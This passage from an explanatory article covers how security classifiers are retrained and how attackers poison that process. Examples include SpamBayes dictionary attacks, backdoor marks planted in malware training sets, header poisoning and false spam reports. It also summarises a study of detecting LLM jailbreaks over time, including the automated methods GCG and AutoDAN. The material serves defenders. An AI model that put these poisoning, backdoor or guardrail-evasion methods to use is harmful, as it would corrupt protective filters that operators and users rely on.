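# Retraining security classifiers under attack: how fast to learn and how far to trust new data

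## How a security classifier is retrained, and the two ways it can go wrong

A security classifier is a trained model that sorts inputs into malicious and legitimate. Examples include spam filters, malware detectors, network intrusion detectors and, more recently, guardrails, which screen the inputs or outputs of language models. The organisation that runs the classifier, its operator, trains it on labelled examples and must keep retraining it because attackers change what they send once their earlier attempts are blocked. Most of the new examples come from live use, such as last week's mail, files uploaded by strangers and messages that users reported as spam. Attackers wrote some of this material, in some cases hoping that the operator would train on it.

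The operator can fail by retraining too slowly, so that a known attack keeps working, or by trusting new data too much, so that an attacker can influence the next version of the classifier. As early as 2006, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues pointed out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that continuous updating lets a learner follow changing conditions but also gives an adversary the chance to influence how it changes.

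### Scores, thresholds and the two error rates

A security classifier usually computes a score for each input and labels the input malicious if the score is above a threshold set by the operator. For example, SpamBayes, a free statistical spam filter, scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in ordinary mail, then combines the word scores into one score for the message. It uses two thresholds to label messages as spam, legitimate, or "unsure" if the score falls between them (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2011).

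The false positive rate is the fraction of legitimate inputs that the classifier flags as malicious. The false negative rate is the fraction of malicious inputs that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

The false negative rate and the false positive rate are fractions of very different totals, so even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. The running example here is a hypothetical mail filter that receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. It catches 980 of those and misses 20, a false negative rate of 2%. It also wrongly flags 999 of the 999,000 legitimate messages, a false positive rate of 0.1%. The filter therefore raises 1,979 alarms a day, and only about half are correct. If the false positive rate rose to 0.2%, only about a third would be correct, so an attacker who wants people to stop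 trusting the filter needs to raise that rate only slightly.

The filter's training pool holds 70,000 labelled items and gains 7,000 a week.

### Why the operator cannot train once and stop

Many learning methods assume that training examples and later inputs follow the same distribution. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call this the stationarity assumption and consider coping with its failure the central problem of learning under attack. One cause of failure is drift, a change over time in the attacks or legitimate traffic that the classifier sees. Another is poisoning, in which someone places examples in the training data so that the retrained classifier makes the errors they want.

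Drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, and *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) rates abrupt drift as the easiest to detect. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) distinguish real drift, where the right label for a given input changes, from virtual drift, where only the mix of inputs changes. If a certain style of parcel notice was harmless last year and is mostly phishing now, the drift is real and the filter's old rule is wrong. Virtual drift can occur when a large company moves its invoices to a new billing system. The invoices are still legitimate but look unlike anything in the pool, which can trigger an unnecessary retraining.

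In security, attackers cause much of the drift on purpose. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) treats this as a special kind of drift in the malicious class, caused by attackers who first study how the detector behaves. Research cited in *Trident* (2026) found that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, read the results, and keep modifying the code until nothing flags it. A detector that is never retrained gradually loses accuracy as attackers adapt in this way.

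### The retraining loop

The most common approach in malware detection is to pick new samples at intervals, have experts label them, add them to the training set and retrain the classifier. The full loop has six steps.

1. Collect. The operator keeps copies of live inputs, user reports, and samples from outside sources such as shared malware collections.
2. Select. Seven million messages reach the invented mail filter in a week and 7,000 enter its pool, one in a thousand. The filter's alarms alone come to nearly 14,000 a week, so the operator cannot even label everything that the filter flagged.
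3. Label. A person or a program marks each chosen item as malicious or legitimate. The cheapest labeller is the classifier itself, and retraining a classifier on labels that it assigned itself is called self-labelling.
4. Screen. The operator tests the candidate examples and removes suspect ones before training.
5. Train. The new version learns from the examples inside the training window, the stretch of past data that the operator still uses.
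6. Test and release. The operator tries the new version on a trusted test set, meaning labelled examples that stay out of training and out of outsiders' reach, and then decides whether to put it into service.

The operator's rules for when to retrain, on which data, and when to release the result make up its retraining policy.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a concrete version of the loop, in which an operator runs a malware classifier alongside a separate drift detector. The detector ranks new files by how far they lie from the training data. One of the detectors studied, CADE, compresses each file into a short list of numbers and measures its distance from the average benign file and from the average malicious one. It compares each distance with the median for that class and counts a file as drifted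 if it fits neither class. In one of the two data sets, 6,212 new files arrive in the month under study. In most of the experiments, an analyst can examine only the 500 most drifted files, or about 8% of that month's total. The operator then adds the most drifted files to the training set and retrains both models from scratch.

To evade detection in this arrangement, malware must be classified as benign and stay out of the drift detector's top 500, the files ranked most unusual and sent to an analyst. A poisoned file, however, must look unusual enough to enter the training set, because the files sent to the analyst are also used to train the next version of the classifier.

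Each version of a classifier also affects the next version's training data. Huang and colleagues point out that the previous model usually selects or labels some of the new examples, and that its mistakes affect what users report. Users are more likely to notice spam in the inbox than a legitimate message in the spam folder, so their corrections tend to miss the second kind of error.

### Operator-curated data, and who can touch it

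Operator-curated data are training examples that the operator gathers, selects and labels, often from traffic and reports that outsiders can influence. Outsiders usually cannot edit the data set directly, but they can send messages, files or reports that the operator then chooses to train on.

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack of this kind. The attacker submits files to an antivirus labelling service through its normal public channels. Developers of other malware detectors later collect those files and the service's labels, and train on both. The attacker needs no access to the developers' training pipelines and no knowledge of their detectors. *WAPP* (2026) concerns web firewalls that learn from live traffic which requests to allow. Attackers can likewise target the policy these firewalls learn through the traffic used to train it.

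Being able to add training data is different from being able to change it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), counts both as data poisoning, which it says covers "inserting or modifying" training samples, but Huang and colleagues separate them because they limit the attacker in different ways. In their insertion model, an attacker such as a spammer can write new examples freely but can get only a small number of them into the training data. In their alteration model, the attacker can affect any or all of the records, but each only to a limited degree. Their example is a detector that watches traffic volumes on a backbone network. Each record covers a slice of time, so an attacker can't add one, but can raise the recorded volumes by sending traffic through the network, without breaking into a database.

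The attacker's share is the fraction of the training data that the attacker controls. For the mail filter, it is measured in accepted messages, and it depends on whether the total is the new batch or the whole pool. An attacker who gets 70 messages into the filter's weekly batch of 7,000 controls 1% of that batch. Once the operator adds the batch to the 70,000 older items, the same 70 messages are about 0.09% of the pool.

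Barreno and colleagues report a 1993 result by Kearns and Li that an attacker who controls a share of ε/(1 + ε) or more of the training data can in general prevent a learner from getting its error rate down to ε. For a target of 1% error, that share is just under 1%. The result covers the worst case, in which the attacker has full control over those examples and the honest ones come from the same distribution as later inputs. Real attackers have less freedom, and real training data matches live traffic less closely, so the result is more useful as a warning about small percentages than as a prediction for any one filter.

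Attackers differ most in how much they can influence the labels on training data. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, separate label-flip attacks, which give training examples wrong labels, from clean-label attacks, which leave the labels correct and slightly alter the examples themselves. Yang and colleagues assume that a rough manual check gets every label right, so their attacker has to submit harmless files with small additions. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, the labeller is antivirus software, and the attacker can see what label each modified file receives and pass on the mislabelled ones. This attacker has no more authority over labels than the one in Yang's study, but the labeller is easier to fool. Mail is an intermediate case. Huang and colleagues doubted that people would mislabel their own mail to corrupt their own filter, except on web mail services,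 where many account holders may themselves be malicious.

### The Barreno classification

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks on learning systems along three axes. The first is influence. A causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for inputs that the trained classifier gets wrong. The second is the kind of harm. An integrity attack aims to get malicious inputs past the classifier, while an availability attack aims to make it block so much legitimate traffic that it is useless or somebody switches it off. The third is specificity, which ranges from targeted attacks on one or a few inputs to indiscriminate attacks, where any success in a broad class will do. The axes are independent, so there are eight combinations, and spam filtering provides examples of them all. The table omits specificity because each entry has both a targeted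 and an indiscriminate form.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Send harmless mail that resembles a coming spam campaign, so that the retrained filter passes the campaign | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail |
| Exploratory | Reword or disguise spam until the current filter passes it | Forge the victim's address on a spam run, so that bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail |

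The causative integrity attack is the least intuitive. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, an attacker rearranges the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" into "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which reads as advice. A filter that only checks which words are present cannot distinguish the two, so if the operator trains it on the advice as legitimate mail, the pitch becomes more likely to get through. The attacker's main limitation is that the filter has to retrain on the advice before the campaign begins. That wait is shorter if the operator retrains often and on a schedule that outsiders can guess.

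A backdoor is a causative integrity attack in which the attacker poisons the training data so that the classifier learns to pass any input carrying a chosen mark. The attacker has to put the mark on training examples first and on malicious inputs later, and NIST notes that no other attacks in the literature need control over both. The classifier can still perform normally on unmarked inputs, which makes a backdoor hard to find by ordinary testing.

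Integrity and availability are less distinct in practice than in the table. In discussing their own spam-filter attacks, Huang and colleagues observe that people who lose too much real mail turn the filter off, which lets the spam through.

### Why speed and caution pull against each other

Exploratory attacks are the reason for retraining. Causative attacks exploit it. A policy that answers the first quickly gives more room to the second, and Barreno and colleagues had already written this trade-off into an equation in 2006. The learner picks the rule f that minimises

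Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λJ(f)

where the sum adds up the errors on the training examples, J(f) is a penalty on complicated rules, and λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. With a large λ, new examples have less influence on the result. With a small one the classifier follows them closely. Nothing in the formula records who sent example i, so λ slows down learning from honest and dishonest examples alike.

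An operator can't easily tell new attacks from messages written to corrupt the training pool, because the two look much the same on arrival. Suppose that 200 of the mail filter's 1,000 daily malicious messages switch to a form that it misses completely. The false negative rate rises from 2% to about 22%, and 1,400 of these messages get through in the week before the next retraining, so the operator wants examples in the pool as soon as possible. Now suppose that somebody instead sends 200 messages a day to corrupt the pool. Either group would be a tiny part of the day's mail, unlike earlier mail, and from senders with no history. A rule that selects unusual mail for training would therefore let in the corrupting messages, and a rule that discards unusual mail as suspect would also remove the examples the operator needs.

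Korycki and Krawczyk found that existing drift detectors do not help here, because they measure how much new data differs from old data without examining its content. They describe two kinds of damage. During a stable period, poisoned data can make the system adapt to a change that never happened. During a real change, poisoned data that contradicts the change slows or cancels the adaptation. Scattered bad examples at a low rate may show up as outliers, but a coherent set built to look like a new, genuine pattern will not.

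Their proposed solution is a detector that learns to separate real drift from malicious drift. They expect real drift to make up a growing share of the stream, while attacks come periodically and usually make up a small portion of it. That expectation is doubtful for a mail filter, where all malicious mail together is 0.1% of traffic and a genuine new campaign is also small and may also stop after a week, though it may hold for a shop tracking its customers' tastes.

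Good labelling does not solve the problem either, because decoys still take up experts' limited time. If an attacker's decoy messages account for 1,400 of the week's 7,000 labels, they use up a fifth of the labelling effort, even if the experts recognise every one.

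## What attackers gain by feeding the retraining process

An attacker who gets messages into a training pool can, at the least, waste the operator's labelling time. If the operator trains on the messages, the next version of the classifier may block legitimate traffic or let malicious inputs through. In most of the experiments below, the planted examples were labelled correctly, so perfect labelling would not have kept them out.

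### The SpamBayes attacks

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They imagined an organisation that filters all its staff's mail with SpamBayes and retrains it about once a week on everything that arrived. The attacker can write any message body but has little control over the headers, and every attack message enters the training pool correctly labelled as spam.

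The attack works through the scores that SpamBayes gives to words. The raw score of a word w is

P(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

where s(w) is the fraction of the pool's spam messages that contain the word, and h(w) is the same fraction for its legitimate messages. A word that has appeared only once or twice is weak evidence, so SpamBayes pulls its score towards a neutral 0.5. With the default settings, which Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, sets out, the adjusted score is

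f(w) = (0.5 + n·P(w)) / (1 + n)

where n is the number of messages in the pool that contain the word.

In an invented pool of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, the word "quotation" appears in 2 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones. Its adjusted score is 0.11, so the filter treats it as good evidence that a message is legitimate. An attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word, and the filter retrains on them as spam. The word now appears in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, its adjusted score rises to 0.83, and it counts against any message that contains it. Common words are harder to move. If "meeting" appears in 100 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, the same attack raises its score only from 0.09 to 0.16. The damage therefore falls mostly on rarer words, such as names, products and technical terms.

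A message's total score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on at most 150 of its words, the ones whose scores are furthest from 0.5. By default, a message is marked "unsure" if it scores above 0.15 and spam if it scores above 0.9. Raising one word's score never lowers a message's total, and adding a word to an attack message doesn't weaken the effect of its other words. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail except its language therefore does best to include every word in that language.

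Nelson and colleagues called this the dictionary attack and tried it with several word lists. One was an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another held the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet posts, and it did more damage because it included the slang and misspellings found in real mail. After 101 messages built from the Usenet list were added to a pool of 10,000, a share of 1%, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would be better off without the filter at that point. In his later thesis, Nelson found that a list of 25,000 words also made the filter unusable at the same 1% share.

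The attacker's share of the text was far larger than that 1% share of messages. At 2% of the pool, the 204 attack messages built from the Usenet list contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, or about 86% of the words in the poisoned pool. A limit on message length would force the attacker to send many more messages. If the operator trained only on messages of up to 1,000 words, the attacker would need about 9,000 of them to put each of the 90,000 words into 101 messages, which is nearly as many as the honest pool holds.

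The focused attack needs far fewer words because it aims at a single message. In an example from Nelson and colleagues, a contractor tries to keep a customer from seeing a competitor's bid by sending the customer spam that contains the competitor's name, its products and its employees' names. The team tested the attack on 20 legitimate messages chosen at random, with 300 attack messages added to a pool of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target, SpamBayes changed its verdict on 12 of the 20. Partial knowledge was enough because the spam scores of the guessed words rose sharply while those of the other words fell only slightly. Twenty targets is a small sample. This attacker also knew more than the dictionary attacker and needed a larger share of the pool, nearly 6%. But the focused attack is harder to notice because other mail keeps arriving as before, and a screening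 test that caught every dictionary attack message missed the focused ones.

It is hard to tell whether anyone has used these attacks outside the laboratory. Nelson's thesis reproduces four real emails that he found suspiciously similar to such attacks. None contains a sales pitch or other spam content, and three are full of rare words that a filter trained on them would probably learn to associate with spam. But spammers also add innocent words to get past the current filter, so we can't know from the emails alone what their senders wanted.

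### Getting someone else's traffic blocked

SpamBayes learns from the words in a message, but Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes a similar attack on a model that uses only technical headers, such as the order of the header fields, the message's ID and the name of the mail program. Engineers at the antivirus company Kaspersky poisoned this model, DeepQuarantine, a neural network in their own mail filter that holds back suspicious messages until the filter has newer rules to check them against. DeepQuarantine's training labels come automatically from the wider anti-spam system, which can also react to the message body.

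An attacker can exploit a model that learns from only part of the information used to label each message. He imitates the headers of a rival company's mail and puts an obvious advertisement or a known phishing link in the body. The system correctly labels the message as spam. DeepQuarantine then learns from the headers alone, so it learns to classify mail with the rival's headers as probably spam.

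In the plain version of the attack, the model became strongly inclined to quarantine the rival's real mail once poisoned examples passed 5% of the training data. The engineers were not very alarmed, because an attacker would need to supply more than 5 million of a model's 100 million training messages, and they expected to detect that many through monitoring. They then added a mark, a timestamp in the message ID that matched the new model's release date, and 0.1% was enough, or 100,000 of the same 100 million messages. The mark works as a backdoor in reverse, making the classifier block mail instead of passing it.

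Neither version visibly changed the model's precision (the fraction of its spam verdicts that are right) or its recall (the fraction of spam that it catches), because one company's mail is too small a part of the total. Attackers are unlikely to know a release date in advance, so the engineers also tried a timestamp a year in the future, which did not show up in their tests before release. The engineers inserted the poisoned headers into the data themselves, already labelled as spam, so the results show what the model learns from such examples but not how many a real attacker could get into the data.

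Systems that write their own blocking rules can fail in a similar way. Autograph monitored a network for machines behaving suspiciously and derived rules from their traffic to stop worms, which are programs that spread between computers by themselves. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) made it block legitimate traffic. As Nelson and colleagues summarise the method, the attacker's machine first does something that Autograph flags as suspicious, then sends traffic that resembles legitimate traffic. Autograph derives a rule from this traffic, and the rule blocks the legitimate traffic too. In this case the labels are wrong, because Autograph judges traffic by the machine that sent it.

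Chung and Mok (2007) argued that checking each new rule against a stored collection of normal traffic, and discarding any rule that would block it, doesn't solve the problem. They devised two further attacks that the check cannot stop if the normal traffic has certain characteristics, which they considered common in practice.

Where users can report content, an attacker may be able to do harm through false reports alone. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) draws on his experience fighting abuse at Google to describe people who report or rate legitimate content in bad faith to remove a competitor, get revenge or cover their own tracks. He shows a post from a black-market forum on how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. Other attackers add fake likes to somebody else's content so that the platform punishes its owner. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of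 one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Apple and Google stores. That attack involved a ranking and could do harm without any classifier being retrained, but the same crowd could supply thousands of false labels to an operator who trains on user reports.

### Getting malicious inputs through

Spammers can also report their own mail as legitimate. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is direct evidence from an operator that organised attackers target the retraining process, but weaker evidence that they succeed, because Bursztein doesn't give the outcome of any of the four attempts.

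Unlike the spammer in the SpamBayes study, these groups supply the labels as well as the messages, so they can directly train the filter to treat a campaign as legitimate. They need many accounts, especially where the operator limits how much each reporter can contribute, but they can buy them. Bursztein describes active black markets in accounts and internet addresses, and blames much of these markets' growth on the limits that websites place on each user.

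An attacker can also make a classifier miss attacks without any false labels. Newsome, Karp and Song demonstrated this in *Paragraph* (2006) on Polygraph, which generates signatures for worms whose code varies from copy to copy. One of Polygraph's methods finds the strings of bytes that appear in every captured copy of a worm and flags only traffic that contains all of them. The attacker adds strings that the worm doesn't need, each to only some of the copies. By chance, some of these strings appear in every copy Polygraph has captured, so they become part of the signature. Polygraph then misses later copies that lack any one of them.

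Suppose that the attacker uses α unnecessary strings and includes each in a given copy with probability p. After Polygraph has captured s copies, about αpˢ of the strings will have appeared in all of them. A new copy has to contain every one of those to match, so the expected false negative rate is

1 − p^(αpˢ)

With 400 strings and p = 0.995, the formula gives a false negative rate of about 85% after 10 captured copies, 70% after 100 and 15% after 500. The attack therefore delays learning without preventing it, but the delay is enough for a fast-spreading worm to infect many more machines. Newsome and colleagues calculated that a worm that Polygraph could otherwise have stopped after it infected 0.5% of vulnerable machines would infect 33% of them. They assumed that Polygraph keeps its old samples when new ones arrive. If it learned only from the latest few, the attacker could keep it from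 ever finding a correct signature.

Polygraph was unusually easy to mislead in this way because a copy escapes if it lacks even one of the required strings. SpamBayes weighs many words together, so it does not have this weakness. The result is still relevant to any operator who has to write a rule from the first few examples of a new attack, because the attacker has the most control over those examples.

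### Backdoors in malware detectors

Companies that build malware detectors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and many of these come from public labelling services, where attackers can submit files too. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a backdoor attack that uses these services. The attacker adds a chosen mark to harmless programs and submits them, and antivirus engines correctly label them harmless. After a company has trained its detector on these files, the attacker puts the same mark on malware so that the detector will classify it as harmless.

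The mark is a particular combination of values in properties the detector measures, such as file size. The team chose it using a tool that estimates how strongly each property pushes the detector towards one verdict or the other. They then tested the attack on EMBER, a public dataset on Windows programs with 600,000 labelled training examples.

In one test, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and was free to choose which properties to use as a mark. The attacker marked 6,000 harmless examples, 1% of the training set, using only 8 of the 2,351 properties. After training on these examples, a detector built from decision trees caught less than 3% of malware carrying the same mark, though it had caught all of that malware before the attack. With only 1,500 marked examples, it still missed more than half of the marked malware. Accuracy on unmarked files changed by less than 0.1% on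 average. A neural network trained on the same data was harder to fool and needed a larger mark.

Real programs stop working if somebody changes their properties at will. The team found 17 properties that their own software could alter in almost any Windows program, and success fell once they kept to those:

- An attacker who could only send files to the detector and observe its output reduced detection of marked malware to about 45%, again with 1% of the training set.
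- Detection was about 55% when the attacker had to design the mark on a different kind of model.
- It was about 89% when he also had only a fifth of the training data and chose a mark that blended in with honest files. Raising the poison to 4% of the training set brought this down to about 60%.

A combination of values that no honest file shares has a strong effect on the detector, but it also makes the poisoned files easier to find. Poisoned files are much harder to spot if they use a combination that many honest files already have, but the effect is weaker. In one comparison with the 17 properties, the first kind of combination cut detection to 56% and the second only to 83%.

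The team also ran a sample of the altered programs. Every harmless program they managed to mark kept its harmless label, while the marked malware still did its damage in 61–66% of cases. The failures hardly matter to an attacker who can choose which malware to release. Similar attacks worked on detectors for PDF files, where poisoning 1.5% of the training set cut detection of marked malware to about 21%, and for Android apps, where poisoning 2% cut it to about 43%. *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments* (Severi, 2024) later extended the approach to network traffic classifiers.

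### How realistic the assumed access is

Severi and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker has to know which properties (features) the detector measures. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) examined how much such assumptions matter. Its FAIL framework describes an attacker by the features he knows, the learning algorithm he knows, the training instances he has, and his leverage, meaning the features he can change.

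Suciu and colleagues tested it with their own attack, StingRay, on a copy of an Android malware detector. StingRay is meant to get one particular malicious app past the detector by planting harmless apps, up to 0.5% of the training set, that each share about ten features with the malicious one. They ran 1,717 of these attacks under different limits. A real attacker would first try the attack on his own model, so they recorded how often it seemed to work there and how often it worked on the real detector.

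| Limit on the attacker | Success on his own model | Success on the real detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Uses a different training method | 42% | 33% |
| Has 10% of the training apps | 69% | 27% |
| Can change only the features in an app's manifest, about 40% of the total | 32% | 32% |
| Can change only those, and has 10% of the training apps | 49% | 16% |

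Hiding some of the features did the most to protect this detector, and it also gave the attacker false confidence. Keeping the training method secret helped much less. Suciu and colleagues note that commercial detectors often combine known features with undisclosed ones, such as a file's reputation. An attacker facing such a detector would probably do worse than the headline figures for either attack. Secrecy protects less when the file format itself determines the features, and Severi and colleagues use this point to partly defend their assumption.

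The attacker's leverage over the features mattered in other systems too. One system used Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software flaws criminals would exploit. The attacker could post unlimited tweets but couldn't edit the databases, and only 6% of attacks succeeded. Another system predicted which organisations would suffer a data breach. Attacks on it succeeded 5% of the time when the attacker had little influence over the features and 63% of the time when he had more.

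Getting the altered apps labeled harmless was easier. Suciu and colleagues built thousands of these Android apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a public scanning service. Of the 11,847 made from apps that VirusTotal labeled harmless, 89% kept that label. The attacker could have raised that share by copying fewer features into each app.

By these measures, a spam filter is vulnerable. SpamBayes's code is public, its main features are words, and the sender writes all the words in the body. The dictionary attacker needed no copy of the victim's mail and no access to the filter, which helps explain how so few messages did so much harm.

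The attacker still has to get enough examples accepted. One per cent of a commercial malware collection is between 100,000 and several million files. For the invented mail filter, whose pool will hold 77,000 messages after the next weekly update, 1% is 770 messages, or 11% of that week's new examples. If the operator picked one message in a thousand at random, the attacker would have to send about 770,000 in a week, when only 7,000 malicious messages normally arrive. If the operator instead picked the messages that looked most unusual or that users had reported, the attacker might need to send only slightly more than 770.

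## Deciding how often to retrain

To decide whether to retrain weekly or quarterly, for example, an operator needs to know how quickly the classifier gets worse without updates. Operators can estimate this from old data, but they can easily design a test that makes the classifier look far more durable than it is.

### Measuring decay

The basic method is to train on one period and test on each later period separately. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) did this with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malware. It trained detectors on the 2014 apps and tested them on each month of the next two years. The main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect classifier.

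They also ran cross-validation, the more common test, which shuffles all the data, splits it into ten parts, and trains on nine parts and tests on the tenth, until each part has been tested. A detector called DREBIN scored 0.91 in that test, but only 0.58 when every training app was older than every test app. Another, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Malware comes in families of close relatives, so shuffling puts at least one member of nearly every family into the training set. A deployed detector has to classify malware from new families without having trained on any of their members.

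Pendlebury and colleagues argue for three rules:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- The malicious and legitimate examples in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by the version of Android's programming interface that they use.
- The test data must contain malware in the proportion found in live use. On a test set that is half malicious, the invented mail filter would have a precision of 99.9%, against about 50% in service.

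To compare detectors over a whole test period, they average the monthly scores into a single number, the area under time:

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ (f(k) + f(k + 1)) / 2

Here f(k) is the score in month k, N is the number of months, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an AUT of 0.7, and so does one that scores 0.7 every month. An operator who retrains monthly should prefer the first, because a new version would replace it before it fell to 0.7. Similarly, a neural network in the study had a better AUT than DREBIN over two years, 0.64 to 0.58, but DREBIN did better for the first few months. The best classifier therefore depends partly on how often the operator plans to retrain.

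An operator can use the same method to compare schedules by replaying a year or two of stored traffic with weekly, monthly and quarterly retraining. Each retrained classifier should learn only from examples and labels that the operator had at the time. This rule is easier to break with labels than with examples. Antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, which is partly why Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in 2016. A replay that uses the settled verdicts makes frequent retraining look better than it would have been. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

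### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of retraining schedules on a guardrail. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. The study covers universal jailbreaks, in which a reusable piece of text, called the exploit, works with almost any harmful request the user adds to it.

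The data set holds 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests from February to December 2023. The benign requests are real messages to a chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online forums, and the team checked those by hand. The other 3,000 simulate what people might have used each day. The website JailbreakChat let users vote on exploits, and the team recovered the vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site. For each day they drew ten of 76 exploits, half the time favouring those with the most votes and half the time those gaining votes fastest. They paired each exploit with a different harmful request.

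The detector was a small language model, fine-tuned on the first month of data with human labels. Without retraining, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. In the main experiment, the team retrained it every week on its own labels. The current version labelled the week's prompts, and the next version trained on everything collected so far. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, this detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, the same as a detector retrained every week with human labels on every prompt. A detector that was never retrained caught 95.8%.

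Weekly retraining was no better than monthly in this set-up. On the last month of data, detectors retrained on their own labels caught 99.7% under either schedule, compared with 94.5% for the detector without retraining. Drift was slow enough that a month-old version could still label new prompts correctly.

Self-labelling was much less reliable when the team changed other parts of the set-up. The figures below are the share of jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate.

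| Set-up | Never retrained | Retrained on human labels | Retrained on own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of starting data, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of starting data, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| One week of starting data, monthly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 96.7% |
| As in the first row, but retrained only on the most uncertain half of the data | 98.0% | not tested | 97.8% |
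| As in the first row, with a model a third of the size | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| As in the first row, but training only a final classification layer | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

In four of the six rows, a detector retrained on its own labels did worse than one that was never retrained. Human labels worked well in every set-up where the team tried them. The result for uncertain cases is a problem for an operator on a tight budget, because those cases are the obvious ones to retrain on but also the ones the detector is most likely to label wrongly. Except for the main comparison, the team ran each experiment only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

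Self-labelling was also easier on this data than it would be for most operators, because about one prompt in six was a jailbreak. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly label about 20 benign requests as jailbreaks, alongside almost 3,900 real ones. The mail filter has the same false positive rate, but malicious messages are so rare in its traffic that, if it trained on its own labels, half of its new "malicious" examples would be legitimate mail.

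Piet and colleagues assume an attacker who is unaware of the detector or doesn't adapt to it, so their result is little evidence about poisoning. Self-labelling looks like a poor choice against an attacker who does adapt, because the detector labels any malicious prompt it misses "benign" and the next version learns from that label. The attacker only has to get past the classifier, without also fooling an analyst or a labelling service. Research on malware has the same gap. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) point out in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* that researchers have designed and tested drift-adapting detectors only for accuracy on unaltered files.

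The detector also failed on attacks unlike those in its training data. GCG and AutoDAN are automated methods that search for text that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Among the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer, the detector caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN.

For such cases the team built a second system, active monitoring, which classifies a prompt by its effects. It takes prompts that drew a harmful response, removes the harmful request and inserts ten others, each asking for a different kind of harm. If the model's answers cover at least five of these kinds, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak. It caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN ones. On the main data set it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that worked, at a false positive rate of 1%. Piet and colleagues consider that rate too high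 for automatic retraining and suggest using the system to flag possible new attacks for an analyst.

### Self-labelling in malware detection

Malware researchers have had worse experiences with self-labelling. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that learned from its own verdicts to avoid labelling costs. It did well at first, but its performance collapsed when later researchers tested it with a realistic ratio of harmless apps to malware. It had trained on its own mistakes and become more confident in them. An improved version still deteriorated quickly when it trained only on its own labels.

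Alam and colleagues designed a more careful method that accepts only confident verdicts and sets a separate confidence threshold for each class, because malware drifts more than harmless software. It also trains on blends of existing examples, which makes the detector's confidence a better indicator of whether it is right. They retrained monthly on most of their five data sets. The table gives the average F1 scores, as percentages, for one type of model, a set of decision trees.

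| Data set | Never retrained | Own labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2019–2021 | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Android apps, 2012–2018 | 66.5 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| Windows programs, 2019–2020 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Windows programs, 2018 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files, 2012 | 97.9 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

Self-labelling roughly matched true labels on the Windows programs, where there was little decay to repair. On the two Android sets, where drift did the most damage, it recovered at most about half of the possible gain. Older self-labelling methods sometimes did much worse than no retraining, and one scored 29.7 on the PDF files.

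On the more recent Android set, a detector retrained every month still missed 41% of the malware, even with every label correct. An operator in that position may gain more from better features or a different model than from retraining more often.

### Calendar or alarm

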